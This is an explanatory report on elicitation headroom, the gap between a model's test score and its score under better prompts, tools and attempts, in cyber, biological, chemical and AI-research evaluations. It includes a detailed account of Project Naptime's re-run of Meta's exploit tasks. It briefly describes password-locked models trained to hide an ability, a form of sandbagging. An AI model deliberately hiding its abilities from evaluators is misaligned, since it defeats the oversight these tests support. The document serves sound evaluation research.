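# Hidden Elicitation Headroom in Cyber, Biological, Chemical and AI Research Evaluations

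## What elicitation headroom is and how it is measured

Elicitation headroom is the gap between an AI model's score on a test and the score the same model reaches when testers give it better prompts, better tools, more attempts or more compute. The gap matters most in tests of hazardous abilities, because a low score there can lead a company to release a model with lighter safeguards. If the score was low only because of the test conditions, people outside the company may later elicit abilities that the company's tests missed. Headroom may differ between fields of risk, and a finding of "not capable" is less reliable where headroom is larger.

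### Hazardous capability evaluations

A hazardous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the aim of such evaluations as finding out whether a system is near or past a capability threshold. In a developer's policy, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Evaluators can seldom test the harm itself. For example, they cannot ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice exam on part of the process, and infer from the score whether the model is near or past the threshold.

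Developers run many of these evaluations themselves before a release. Governments also run their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had started building its team by November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes that team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that focuses on what models can do without human help, run evaluations too.

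METR's (2024) example protocol for such tests lists decisions that a score might determine, including whether a company may keep a model's weights at all (thieves might take them), use the model internally, deploy it, or build a larger version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

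A negative finding is a test result that evaluators take to show that a model lacks a hazardous capability. METR's protocol, for example, converts a model's scores into a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can manage. If the horizon is under one hour, METR considers it unlikely that keeping, using or deploying the model, or scaling it up fourfold, carries more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The protocol covers only risks from models that act on their own.

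### Four domains and a typical test of each

Evaluators typically test offensive hacking with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. A program can immediately check whether the string is right. Cybench, one of the benchmarks that *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) catalogues, consists of 40 such tasks.

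Biological weapons assistance is harder to score. Evaluators ask written questions about laboratory work, or they run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone. For chemical weapons assistance, they mostly use written questions. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the general method of asking a model hundreds of questions and marking the answers with software, which is easy when the questions are multiple-choice.

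Tests of autonomous AI research give the model machine learning tasks. METR's 2024 task suite asked models to reproduce published machine learning papers, which METR estimated would take a person 4 to 16 hours. Automated AI research is a less direct hazard than a weapon, but the forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends testing for it as an early warning, since a model that speeds up AI research could quickly bring other dangerous abilities closer.

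Hacking and AI research tests usually run the model as an agent that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding the next step. The software that supplies the tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold. A model can answer written questions without a scaffold, although testers can add one.

### What testers change when they elicit

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved results as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. Elicitation also includes further training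 on relevant examples and raising the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt.

Token budgets are easy to overlook but can determine an evaluation's result. Success on agent tasks tends to rise with the budget, so a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model, according to *CT0* (2026). Under METR's protocol, the compute budget should be worth at least twice what a human would cost for the same task.

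The number of attempts matters in a similar way. Evaluators write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.05 of solving a task on each attempt, its pass@1 on that task is 0.05 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. A published pass@10 is therefore not directly comparable to another test's pass@1.

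More elaborate conditions do not always help, so testers have to try different ones and keep what works. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget improved one model's success rate only negligibly, even though the model had run into its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A scaffold can even lower scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on benchmarks of safe behaviour, not of ability, and found that a scaffold that splits each question among several calls lowered scores by 7.3 percentage points. The splitting step had dropped the answer options from the questions.

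### Why every headroom figure is a lower bound

Write s(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation e. The original test gives s(M, e₀). A re-run under better conditions gives s(M, e₁), and the measured headroom is

s(M, e₁) − s(M, e₀).

The true headroom would replace s(M, e₁) with the model's highest score under any possible elicitation, including every prompt, scaffold and budget. Nobody can try them all. Because that highest score is at least as high as s(M, e₁), the measured headroom cannot exceed the true headroom. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes more generally that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, also acknowledges that current tests cannot yet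 rule out a given harmful capability.

In one setting, researchers know a model's true ability because they built it in. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide an ability until the user enters a password, then tested how well various elicitation techniques brought it out without the password. Such models are useful for comparing techniques, but researchers have no password or record that shows what an ordinary model can do.

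There is no settled definition of a model's "true ability". Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that the field had hardly examined what it means to say that a model can do something. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. This helpful distinction is harder to apply when elicitation includes further training. A short round of training that stops a model refusing questions seems to reveal an ability it already had, while months of training on new material would teach it a new one, and there is no sharp boundary between the two. METR offers a practical substitute, which counts elicitation as adequate when another team could not quickly and predictably raise the score. This standard depends on what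 other teams know how to do, which changes over time.

The lower bound also depends on the higher score being valid. A tester who tries thirty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best result has partly selected for luck, and METR found that success can vary a great deal between repeated runs of an identical agent. METR's protocol therefore has testers tune their methods on one set of tasks and measure on another. Models may also have memorised answers from their training data, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that testers who treat real failures as glitches will overestimate what a model can do. Even if the score is valid, headroom may be smaller in practice than on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

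### Points, ratios and thresholds

Headroom can be stated as a difference in percentage points, as a ratio of the new score to the old, or as a yes-or-no answer to whether the new score crosses a capability threshold. The choice of measure can change which gap looks larger. For example, better elicitation might lift one model from 0.05 to 0.10 on a test and another from 0.80 to 0.95. The first model's score doubles, while the second's rises by only about a fifth, but the second gains 15 percentage points to the first's 5. If a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 0.90, only the second model crosses the threshold.

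| | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Crosses a threshold at 0.90 | No | Yes |
| Chance of ten successes in a row | near 0, before and after | 0.11 to 0.60 |
| Chance of one success in 20 attempts | 0.64 to 0.88 | near 1, before and after |

By ratio, the rise from 0.05 to 0.10 is much the larger. For a decision about safeguards, the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 may matter more, and not only because of where this imaginary threshold lies. If a harmful project needs ten steps to go right one after another, a model with 0.80 reliability at each step finishes about one time in nine, and a model with 0.95 finishes more often than not. The last row of the table points the other way. Where failures cost nothing and an automatic check picks out the one success, the low scores are the ones worth watching. (Both rows treat steps and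 attempts as independent, which real ones seldom quite are.)

Real results show the same divergence. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit more than one answer to a task. This added about 14 points both on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. But the gain as a ratio was 1.40 on HealthBench and 1.27 on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models had started lower on HealthBench.

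Ratios are unreliable when the starting score is near zero. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a security quiz that limited GPT-5.4 to five tokens of output, fewer than the service running the model would accept, so every request returned an error message. The scoring software treated some letters in those messages as answers and reported 0.3% accuracy. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%. The difference is about 81 points and the ratio is about 271, but the ratio is meaningless because the 0.3% came from the wording of the error messages.

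Comparing domains by the ratio of scores after and before elicitation can mislead, because the starting score limits how large the ratio can be. A model that cannot hack at all scores zero on a capture-the-flag suite, so its score can later grow by any factor. Blind guessing on a four-option biology exam earns about 25%, so a score that starts there can at most quadruple. Hacking would therefore show larger ratios even if the hidden ability were equal in both fields. Differences in points are less affected, although they shrink as scores near the top of the scale.

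A small improvement in elicitation can move an agent across a threshold. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level n running from 4^n to 4^(n+1) minutes. The sum of the average success rates at each level is L, and the horizon in hours is 4^L / 60. An agent that solves everything in the two lowest levels, 90% of the tasks in the next (16 minutes to about an hour) and nothing longer has L = 2.9 and a horizon of 56 minutes, which is below METR's one-hour threshold. If a better scaffold raises that 90% to 100%, L becomes 3 and the horizon becomes 64 minutes, which is above the threshold. METR therefore adjusts the measured score upward, before comparing it with any threshold, to account for what further months of elicitation might add.

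### Headroom and progress between models

A newer model may score higher because it has abilities the older one lacks, so its score does not measure the older model's headroom. Published figures often mix gains from the newer model with gains from better elicitation, because testers tend to improve their methods between releases.

In another invented example, an older model scores 0.20 with a plain scaffold, and a year later its successor scores 0.70 with a better one. When someone runs the missing tests, the older model scores 0.30 with the better scaffold and the newer model scores 0.45 with the plain one. The older model therefore has 10 points of headroom. Progress between the models is 25 points with the plain scaffold and 40 with the better one. The 50-point difference between the published scores measures neither headroom nor progress, because both the model and the scaffold changed.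 The newer model has 25 points of headroom, more than the older model's 10, so headroom can grow as models improve.

Separating the two requires comparing results from the same model, tasks and number of attempts, with only the elicitation changed. Google's Project Naptime, which re-ran Meta's vulnerability tests with better tools, is an early example. For token budgets, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) favours a particularly strict form of this comparison, which takes one completed run and calculates how it would have scored under a lower limit. This avoids the random variation of a fresh run.

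To measure progress, testers do the reverse and hold the elicitation fixed while the model changes. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pull ahead at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, so a comparison at one small budget can miss much of the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range. Few developers publish such comparisons, and when a company's risk rating rises between releases, outsiders often cannot tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the testing.

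## Why tasks that need tools might hide more ability than tasks that need knowledge

Headroom probably grows with the number of steps in a task. To break into a network, a model must get dozens of steps right, and better tools can help it notice and repair a mistake at any of them. Small improvements at each step then multiply into a large improvement over the whole task. An exam question gives the model only one chance to go wrong, so a better prompt can remove only that one error. If this argument holds, a low score in hacking or AI research is weaker evidence of inability than a low score on a biology exam.

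### How repairs multiply over a chain of steps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that it notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step ends well if the model gets it right at once or repairs it, which has probability p + (1 − p)r. The task succeeds only if every step ends well, so the chance of overall success is

(p + (1 − p)r)^n.

If a task has 20 steps and the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the task 12% of the time without repairs and 36% of the time if it repairs half its errors. On a single question, the same repair rate raises the score only from 0.90 to 0.95. The model has the same knowledge with or without repairs. The repair rate depends partly on test conditions, such as whether the scaffold shows the model its error messages and whether the token budget allows another try.

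| Steps | No repairs | Half of errors repaired | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 223 |

The ratio keeps growing with length, but the gain in percentage points peaks at about 13 steps and then shrinks, because a very long chain nearly always fails either way. A test that counts only finished chains can therefore miss a large improvement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists results on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but did not finish the whole attack in any of its ten attempts.

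*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls below a chosen value s. Without repairs, this length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At s = 0.5, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the length from about 7 steps to about 14, and raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it from about 34 to about 69.

In practice, an error seldom ends a task at once. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which an error leaves the run "contaminated" until the agent recovers or fails for good. In their invented example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of recovering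 from contamination at each step.

Real agents seem to leave many repairable errors unfixed. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and such evidence is easier to spot in hindsight. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. A better scaffold might prevent some of these errors without changing the model.

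Agents also give up too early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) tested agents on exploiting software vulnerabilities and looked at cases where an agent had written in its notes that a goal was impossible. A DeepSeek model later reached the goal in 10.6% of these cases, and a model called MiMo did so in 13.7%. Both models succeeded about twice as often when they had not written that the goal was impossible, although the goals may also have been easier in those runs.

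### What the steps are in each domain

The steps of a hazardous task fall roughly into six types: recalling a fact, searching for information, computing something, acting through software, running an automatic check, and doing physical work. Testers can give a model a search engine, a command line, and the results of a check. For physical work, better elicitation can only improve the advice the model gives to a person.

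An attack on a computer network consists almost entirely of searches and software actions. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated attack, "The Last Ones", a practice range that UK AISI built. It runs from first reconnaissance to control of a company's network, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Most actions in such an attack quickly succeed or fail, so an agent gets frequent feedback. A capture-the-flag task usually covers only one part of such an attack.

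AI research mixes recalled facts and literature searches with a lot of computation. An agent writes code, runs it and reads a measurement, such as a model's accuracy or speed. This check can be slow because a training run may take hours. No program can score whether a research question was worth asking. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that every task in METR's suite had an automatic score, which is one reason its results might not carry over to real research.

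Biological weapons development involves much more physical work. Anterola and colleagues divide it into six stages and name the main barrier at each. Information is the main barrier only in the planning stage. Two stages depend mainly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and rarely write down, and two depend largely on physical access or operations. In the last stage, the main barrier is institutions that try to detect such work. Existing evaluations mostly measure the planning stage and parts of one later stage.

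Anterola and colleagues do not model chemical weapons separately. Anthropic and OpenAI cover chemical and biological weapons in the same capability thresholds, and a chemical chain probably has a similar mix of knowledge, materials and laboratory work. The last two rows of the table below are therefore rougher than the first two.

| Domain | Number of steps | Quick automatic check | Share of physical work |
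|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Dozens | At most steps | Almost none |
| Autonomous AI research | Many cycles of coding and measurement | Often, though some take hours | Almost none |
| Biological weapons assistance | Six or seven broad stages, each with many steps | Only for some computer work | Large |
| Chemical weapons assistance | Probably similar to biology | Only for some computer work | Large |

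The table describes whole tasks, but the usual tests are shorter. A biology exam question may take a single step, even though the project it stands for takes hundreds. Part of the expected difference in headroom therefore comes from the test format and would shrink if evaluators tested biology with long agent tasks.

Physical work limits how much a model can raise overall success by repairing its errors. If g is the chance that the physical part succeeds, overall success is g(p + (1 − p)r)^n, where n counts only the digital steps. With g = 0.1, repairing half the errors in the 20-step example raises overall success from 1.2% to 3.6%. The ratio is the same as without the physical part, but the gain in percentage points is a tenth as large. Measuring how far a model can make up for missing laboratory skill requires trials with people.

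This limit is less firm than the formula suggests. Anterola and colleagues note that some physical stages have several alternative routes, so multiplying in the odds of only one route understates the risk. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues also expect laboratory automation to turn some physical barriers into problems that software can address. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that a tool can raise the risk without completing the whole chain, because making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain.

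### Why an automatic check matters

An automatic check helps an agent repair errors during a task. Suppose a check catches every error in the 20-step example and the agent gets one retry of each failed step, again with a 0.9 chance of success. The repair rate r is then 0.9, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing the whole task rises from 12% to 82%.

In hacking, an attacker can also usually check which attempt worked, so one success among many failures is enough. An agent that finishes a chain 12% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Someone who asks a model for ten answers to a laboratory question may also receive a right one, but has no quick way to recognise it. If each answer has a 12% chance of being right, choosing one at random still gives them only a 12% chance.

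Experiments with repeated sampling show the same divide. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples eventually exceeded 95%. Methods that had to choose an answer without knowing which was right, such as a majority vote, stopped improving at around 100 samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) observes that only a few domains have a reliable way to check answers, such as code with a test suite, formal proofs and numerical problems with an answer key.

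Checks have to be accurate as well as quick. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites research in which wrong programs that passed their tests limited how much resampling could help. For example, if 5% of a model's answers are right and a check wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, only about half of the answers that pass are right, and more attempts do not improve that share. It is hard to capture a flag by accident, but a higher score in an AI research task may come from a flaw in the scoring.

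A majority vote can replace a check when the most common answer to each step is the right one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way, which let language models finish more than a million steps without a mistake. This is an extreme case of raising the repair rate. It requires a task that testers can divide into steps simple enough that the model usually gets them right, and few research or hacking problems come already divided that way.

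### How headroom weakens a negative finding

Bayes' rule shows how much a negative finding should lower the estimated chance that a model is capable. Here "capable" means that the model would show the hazardous ability under good elicitation. Let π be the chance of this before the test, and let m be the share of capable models that the test misses. If the test never passes an incapable model, the chance that a model is capable after a negative finding is

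πm / (πm + 1 − π).

If the prior probability π that a model is capable is 0.3 and the test misses 10% of capable models, the chance that a model is capable after a negative finding is 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. If the test misses 60%, the chance is 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. Two identical reports of "not capable" can therefore leave risks that differ by a factor of five. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the miss rate of a real dangerous capability evaluation.

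The step chain shows one way a miss rate can become large. Suppose evaluators run the 20-step task ten times and call the model incapable if every run fails. A model that repairs half its errors fails all ten runs only about 1% of the time. Under a poor scaffold that allows no repairs, the same model fails all ten about 27% of the time. With the same prior of 0.3 that the model is capable, the chance that it is capable after a negative finding is 0.5% under the better scaffold and 10% under the poor one. Anterola and colleagues similarly warn that, on the 32-step range, a model that finishes no runs at one token budget may finish some at a larger one.

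The prior matters as much as the miss rate. If a model had only a 5% chance of being capable before the test, a negative result from a test that misses 60% of capable models leaves only a 3% chance. A biology test with little headroom could leave more doubt than a hacking test with a lot, if the model tested on biology was more likely to be capable beforehand. The formula also covers only the ability the test measures, so an exam on planning barely changes the estimated chance of success in a laboratory, however well testers elicit the answers.

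### Objections and the evidence that would settle them

Steps in a real task are not independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too high or too low. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) used one model's success on short tasks to predict a 33.0% success rate on longer ones, but the model managed only 22.2%. One possible reason is that early mistakes lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' earlier answers on a simple addition task, the models made more mistakes of their own. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

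Other evidence suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord first proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In February 2026, he revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding from a new analysis of METR's data that agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies.

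*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this kind of data cannot settle the question. If some tasks are easy for their length and others are hard, the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy ones. The failure rate then appears to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within every task. Running each task repeatedly helps to separate these explanations. For five frontier models in an older METR dataset, Zhao's estimates count against a constant or falling average risk, but in a newer dataset the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

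Whether failures can be repaired matters more for headroom. If an early mistake misled the agent, catching it could rescue the whole run, and dependence between steps then makes elicitation more valuable. If the agent lacks a skill that one step requires, further attempts will fail at the same place. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Retries alone would therefore add less than the formula predicts. Testers could find out whether failures are repairable by correcting the first error in a failed run and letting the agent continue.

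Tasks that need tools may also hide less ability in newer models. Developers now train models to work as agents, so the models may already check their work and use tools well, leaving less for testers to add. In *Beyond Success Rate*, removing a cap of $0.80 per challenge raised GPT-5.5's score on Cybench by only 2.6 points, because the model solved most of the challenges for less than that. But the best models now score about 93% on Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the test cannot show much headroom.

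*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found no general decline in headroom among stronger models. Starace ran five recent models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing and reading files. Before the experiment, he had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks. The gap between its best and worst scaffolds was 28 points excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, and 14 points counting those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points.

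These results may not carry over to hazardous tasks. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, so the scaffold's structure does not explain the whole gap. A better test would run several generations of models on the same long hacking and research tasks, using both a plain and a strong scaffold for each model. If the gap between scaffolds shrank with each generation, training would be replacing elicitation.

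Knowledge tests may also have more headroom than a single-step model predicts, because a difficult biology question can involve finding a paper, extracting a number and calculating with it. With five such steps, the formula gives a gain of 18 points from fixing half the errors, close to the 24 points for a 20-step task. Repeated tries can also help. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions added about as many points on medical conversations as on software engineering. But a person with a real laboratory question often cannot score each answer the way a benchmark can.

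Evaluators could settle this objection by letting the same model use search and computing tools and make repeated tries on both biology questions and hacking tasks, with equal budgets. If scores rose equally on both, dependence on tools would be a poor guide to headroom. If biology scores rose only when the benchmark's answer key was used to pick the best try, the gain would be of little use to someone without the key.

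## Google's Project Naptime re-run of Meta's vulnerability tests

In 2024, two Google researchers working on a project called Naptime reran a set of hacking tests that language models had nearly all failed, this time letting the models reason, use tools and try again. On one group of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. The project shows how much hacking tests can underestimate a model's ability when it has no tools. But the headline improvement of "up to 20x" comes from several changes combined, and the gain on a second group of tasks was much smaller.

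### Meta's original test

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) presented a suite of security tests from Meta. In one part, models had to exploit small, deliberately flawed programs, most of them randomly generated so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

Naptime re-ran two groups of these tasks. In the buffer overflow tasks, a program copies its input into a block of memory without checking that it fits, and the model must supply an input that spills over and changes a neighbouring value. A model earned 0.5 for overwriting the memory and 1.0 for writing the right value. The memory corruption tasks covered a wider range of flaws, and a model scored 1 if it made the program crash and 0 if it didn't.

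The model received the program's whole source file and had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a single answer and no reasoning. It could not run the program or see what its answer did. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times and averaged the scores, so their results measure average performance on a single attempt. They used GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 did not support JSON output.

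Most models scored 0 on the buffer overflow tasks. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Hugging Face's blog post *CyberSecEval 2* repeated this conclusion. Bhatt and colleagues had also said that if models could reliably solve the tasks, they would have made a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities.

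### What Naptime changed

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws. They thought Meta's set-up was unrealistically difficult, because people who look for such flaws form a guess, test it and revise it many times. From their own experience they drew five principles for testing models:

- The model should have space to reason at length before it answers.
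- It should work in an interactive environment, where it can correct near misses.
- It should have specialised tools, such as a debugger and a way to run scripts.
- A program should verify every solution with certainty.
- The model should explore different hypotheses in separate attempts, because Glazunov and Brand found it very inefficient to pursue several in one.

Naptime gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of a function or variable and where else the program uses it. A Python tool runs scripts so the model can calculate numbers and build exact inputs. A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it to show the values in memory. A reporter lets the model declare success, which triggers an automatic check, or give up. Each attempt can last up to 16 steps.

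One published transcript shows how the tools helped. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 replied with a single string of letters, but with Naptime it read the code, built an input with a script and ran the program. The program rejected the input, and the error message showed that the program had read part of the text as a number. The model corrected the input's layout and crashed the program on its second try. The step-chain argument predicts this kind of repair, although Glazunov and Brand presumably chose a clear example.

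Google tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested, and two Gemini models that were not in Meta's paper. It left out the Mistral models because it could not get them to work reliably as agents. As a baseline, it re-ran Meta's original prompt on all four models with the same number of attempts. Each cell below gives the score with Meta's prompt, then with Naptime.

| Model | Buffer overflow, 1 attempt | Buffer overflow, 20 attempts | Memory corruption, 1 attempt | Memory corruption, 20 attempts |
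|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.19 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 to 0.71 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.02 to 0.99 | 0.27 to 0.22 | 0.32 to 0.58 |

The memory corruption columns use a corrected set of tasks and the same improved crash detection on both sides.

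### The 20-fold improvement on buffer overflows

The "20x" improvement compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 on one attempt in Meta's paper with its score of 1.00 using Naptime, counting the best of ten or twenty attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, Naptime raised the model's score from 0.02 to 0.71 for one attempt and from 0.20 to 1.00 for twenty.

The like-for-like ratio at one attempt is about 35. It is larger than the headline ratio because GPT-4 Turbo scored even lower in Google's re-run of the original prompt than in Meta's paper. At twenty attempts, the ratio is only 5. The one-attempt ratio is unreliable because the starting score is near zero, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 28 to 48. The gain in points is steadier, at 69 for one attempt and 80 for twenty.

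Naptime's tools and room to reason account for most of the rise from 0.02 to 1.00, whichever order the changes are counted in. Allowing twenty attempts with Meta's prompt adds 18 points, and switching to Naptime then adds 80. If the switch to Naptime is counted first, it adds 69 points and the extra attempts add 29.

Partial credit makes the difference look smaller than it was. Glazunov and Brand found that every success with Meta's prompt earned only half a point, because the model overwrote the memory but did not write the right value. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 at twenty attempts therefore means that it half-solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. With Naptime, it fully solved all of them within ten attempts. Barnett and Thiergart, who cite Naptime as evidence that testers under-elicit models, write that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities. If Meta's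 runs resembled Google's, the true figure was closer to zero, and the score of 0.05 came from half-solving about 10% of the tasks.

Repeated attempts with Meta's prompt helped only models whose answers varied. To earn the half point, a model had to produce an input whose length fell within a four-byte range. The GPT models sometimes hit that range by luck because their answers varied more than the Gemini models' did. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose only from 0.01 to 0.02 over twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with this approach to level off at about 0.50 as attempts increased.

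One Naptime attempt can use more computing than one attempt with Meta's prompt, because it can contain 16 steps while the other is a single reply. It might be fairer to compare one Naptime attempt with twenty single replies, although this only roughly equalizes computing because a step with tools usually involves more text than a bare answer. On this comparison, GPT-4 Turbo still does far better on buffer overflows with Naptime, scoring 0.71 against 0.20 with Meta's prompt. On the corrected memory corruption tasks, it scores 0.32 either way.

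### Crash detection and flawed tasks in memory corruption

The second headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption. The two GPT models in the re-run had scored lower than 0.24 in Meta's paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.14 and GPT-4 Turbo at 0.16, so that figure apparently belongs to another model that Meta tested. The 0.76 is GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime at twenty attempts. Because the comparison changes the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the crash detection all at once, it does not measure any one model's headroom.

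Better crash detection alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, with Meta's prompt and one attempt. A program that corrupts its own memory does not always crash, so an answer that triggers the flaw can look like a failure. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it touches memory it should not. The score rose because the test now counted successes it had missed, not because the model was better at finding flaws.

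Some of the tasks were also too easy. Many programs used a function that deliberately stopped the program if it met an unexpected character, so a model could crash the program with almost any odd input, without finding the intended flaw. Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut and ran the tests again. GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime at twenty attempts fell from 0.76, which remained the headline figure, to 0.55. Its score with Meta's prompt fell from 0.42 to 0.32. The shortcut had inflated the apparent headroom from 23 points to 34.

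On the corrected tasks, Naptime's tools and extra attempts helped much more together than separately. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with Meta's prompt and one attempt. It scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and twenty attempts, 0.32 with Naptime and one attempt, and 0.55 with Naptime and twenty attempts. A tester who made only one of these changes would have found a gain of 0.06 and might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability.

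Two models scored lower with tools when given one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 0.27 to 0.22 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.22 to 0.19. Chance may explain part of these small drops, but tools also add steps where a model can fail. To finish a Naptime task, a model must request the source code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result. With more attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 0.27, reaching 0.58 with twenty.

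Even these scores were probably not the models' best. Glazunov and Brand did not search extensively for better settings. On the uncorrected tasks, doubling the limit to 32 steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at twenty attempts from 0.60 to 0.76, and doubling the attempts to 40 raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.53 to 0.67. But with Meta's prompt, scores had stopped rising by about twenty attempts.

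### One sentence of instructions

Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tasks did not tell the model that it had to exploit a memory flaw. Glazunov and Brand at first left this out of Naptime's prompt too, but the transcripts suggested that the omission held the smaller models back. They added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to make the program output a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score at twenty attempts then rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

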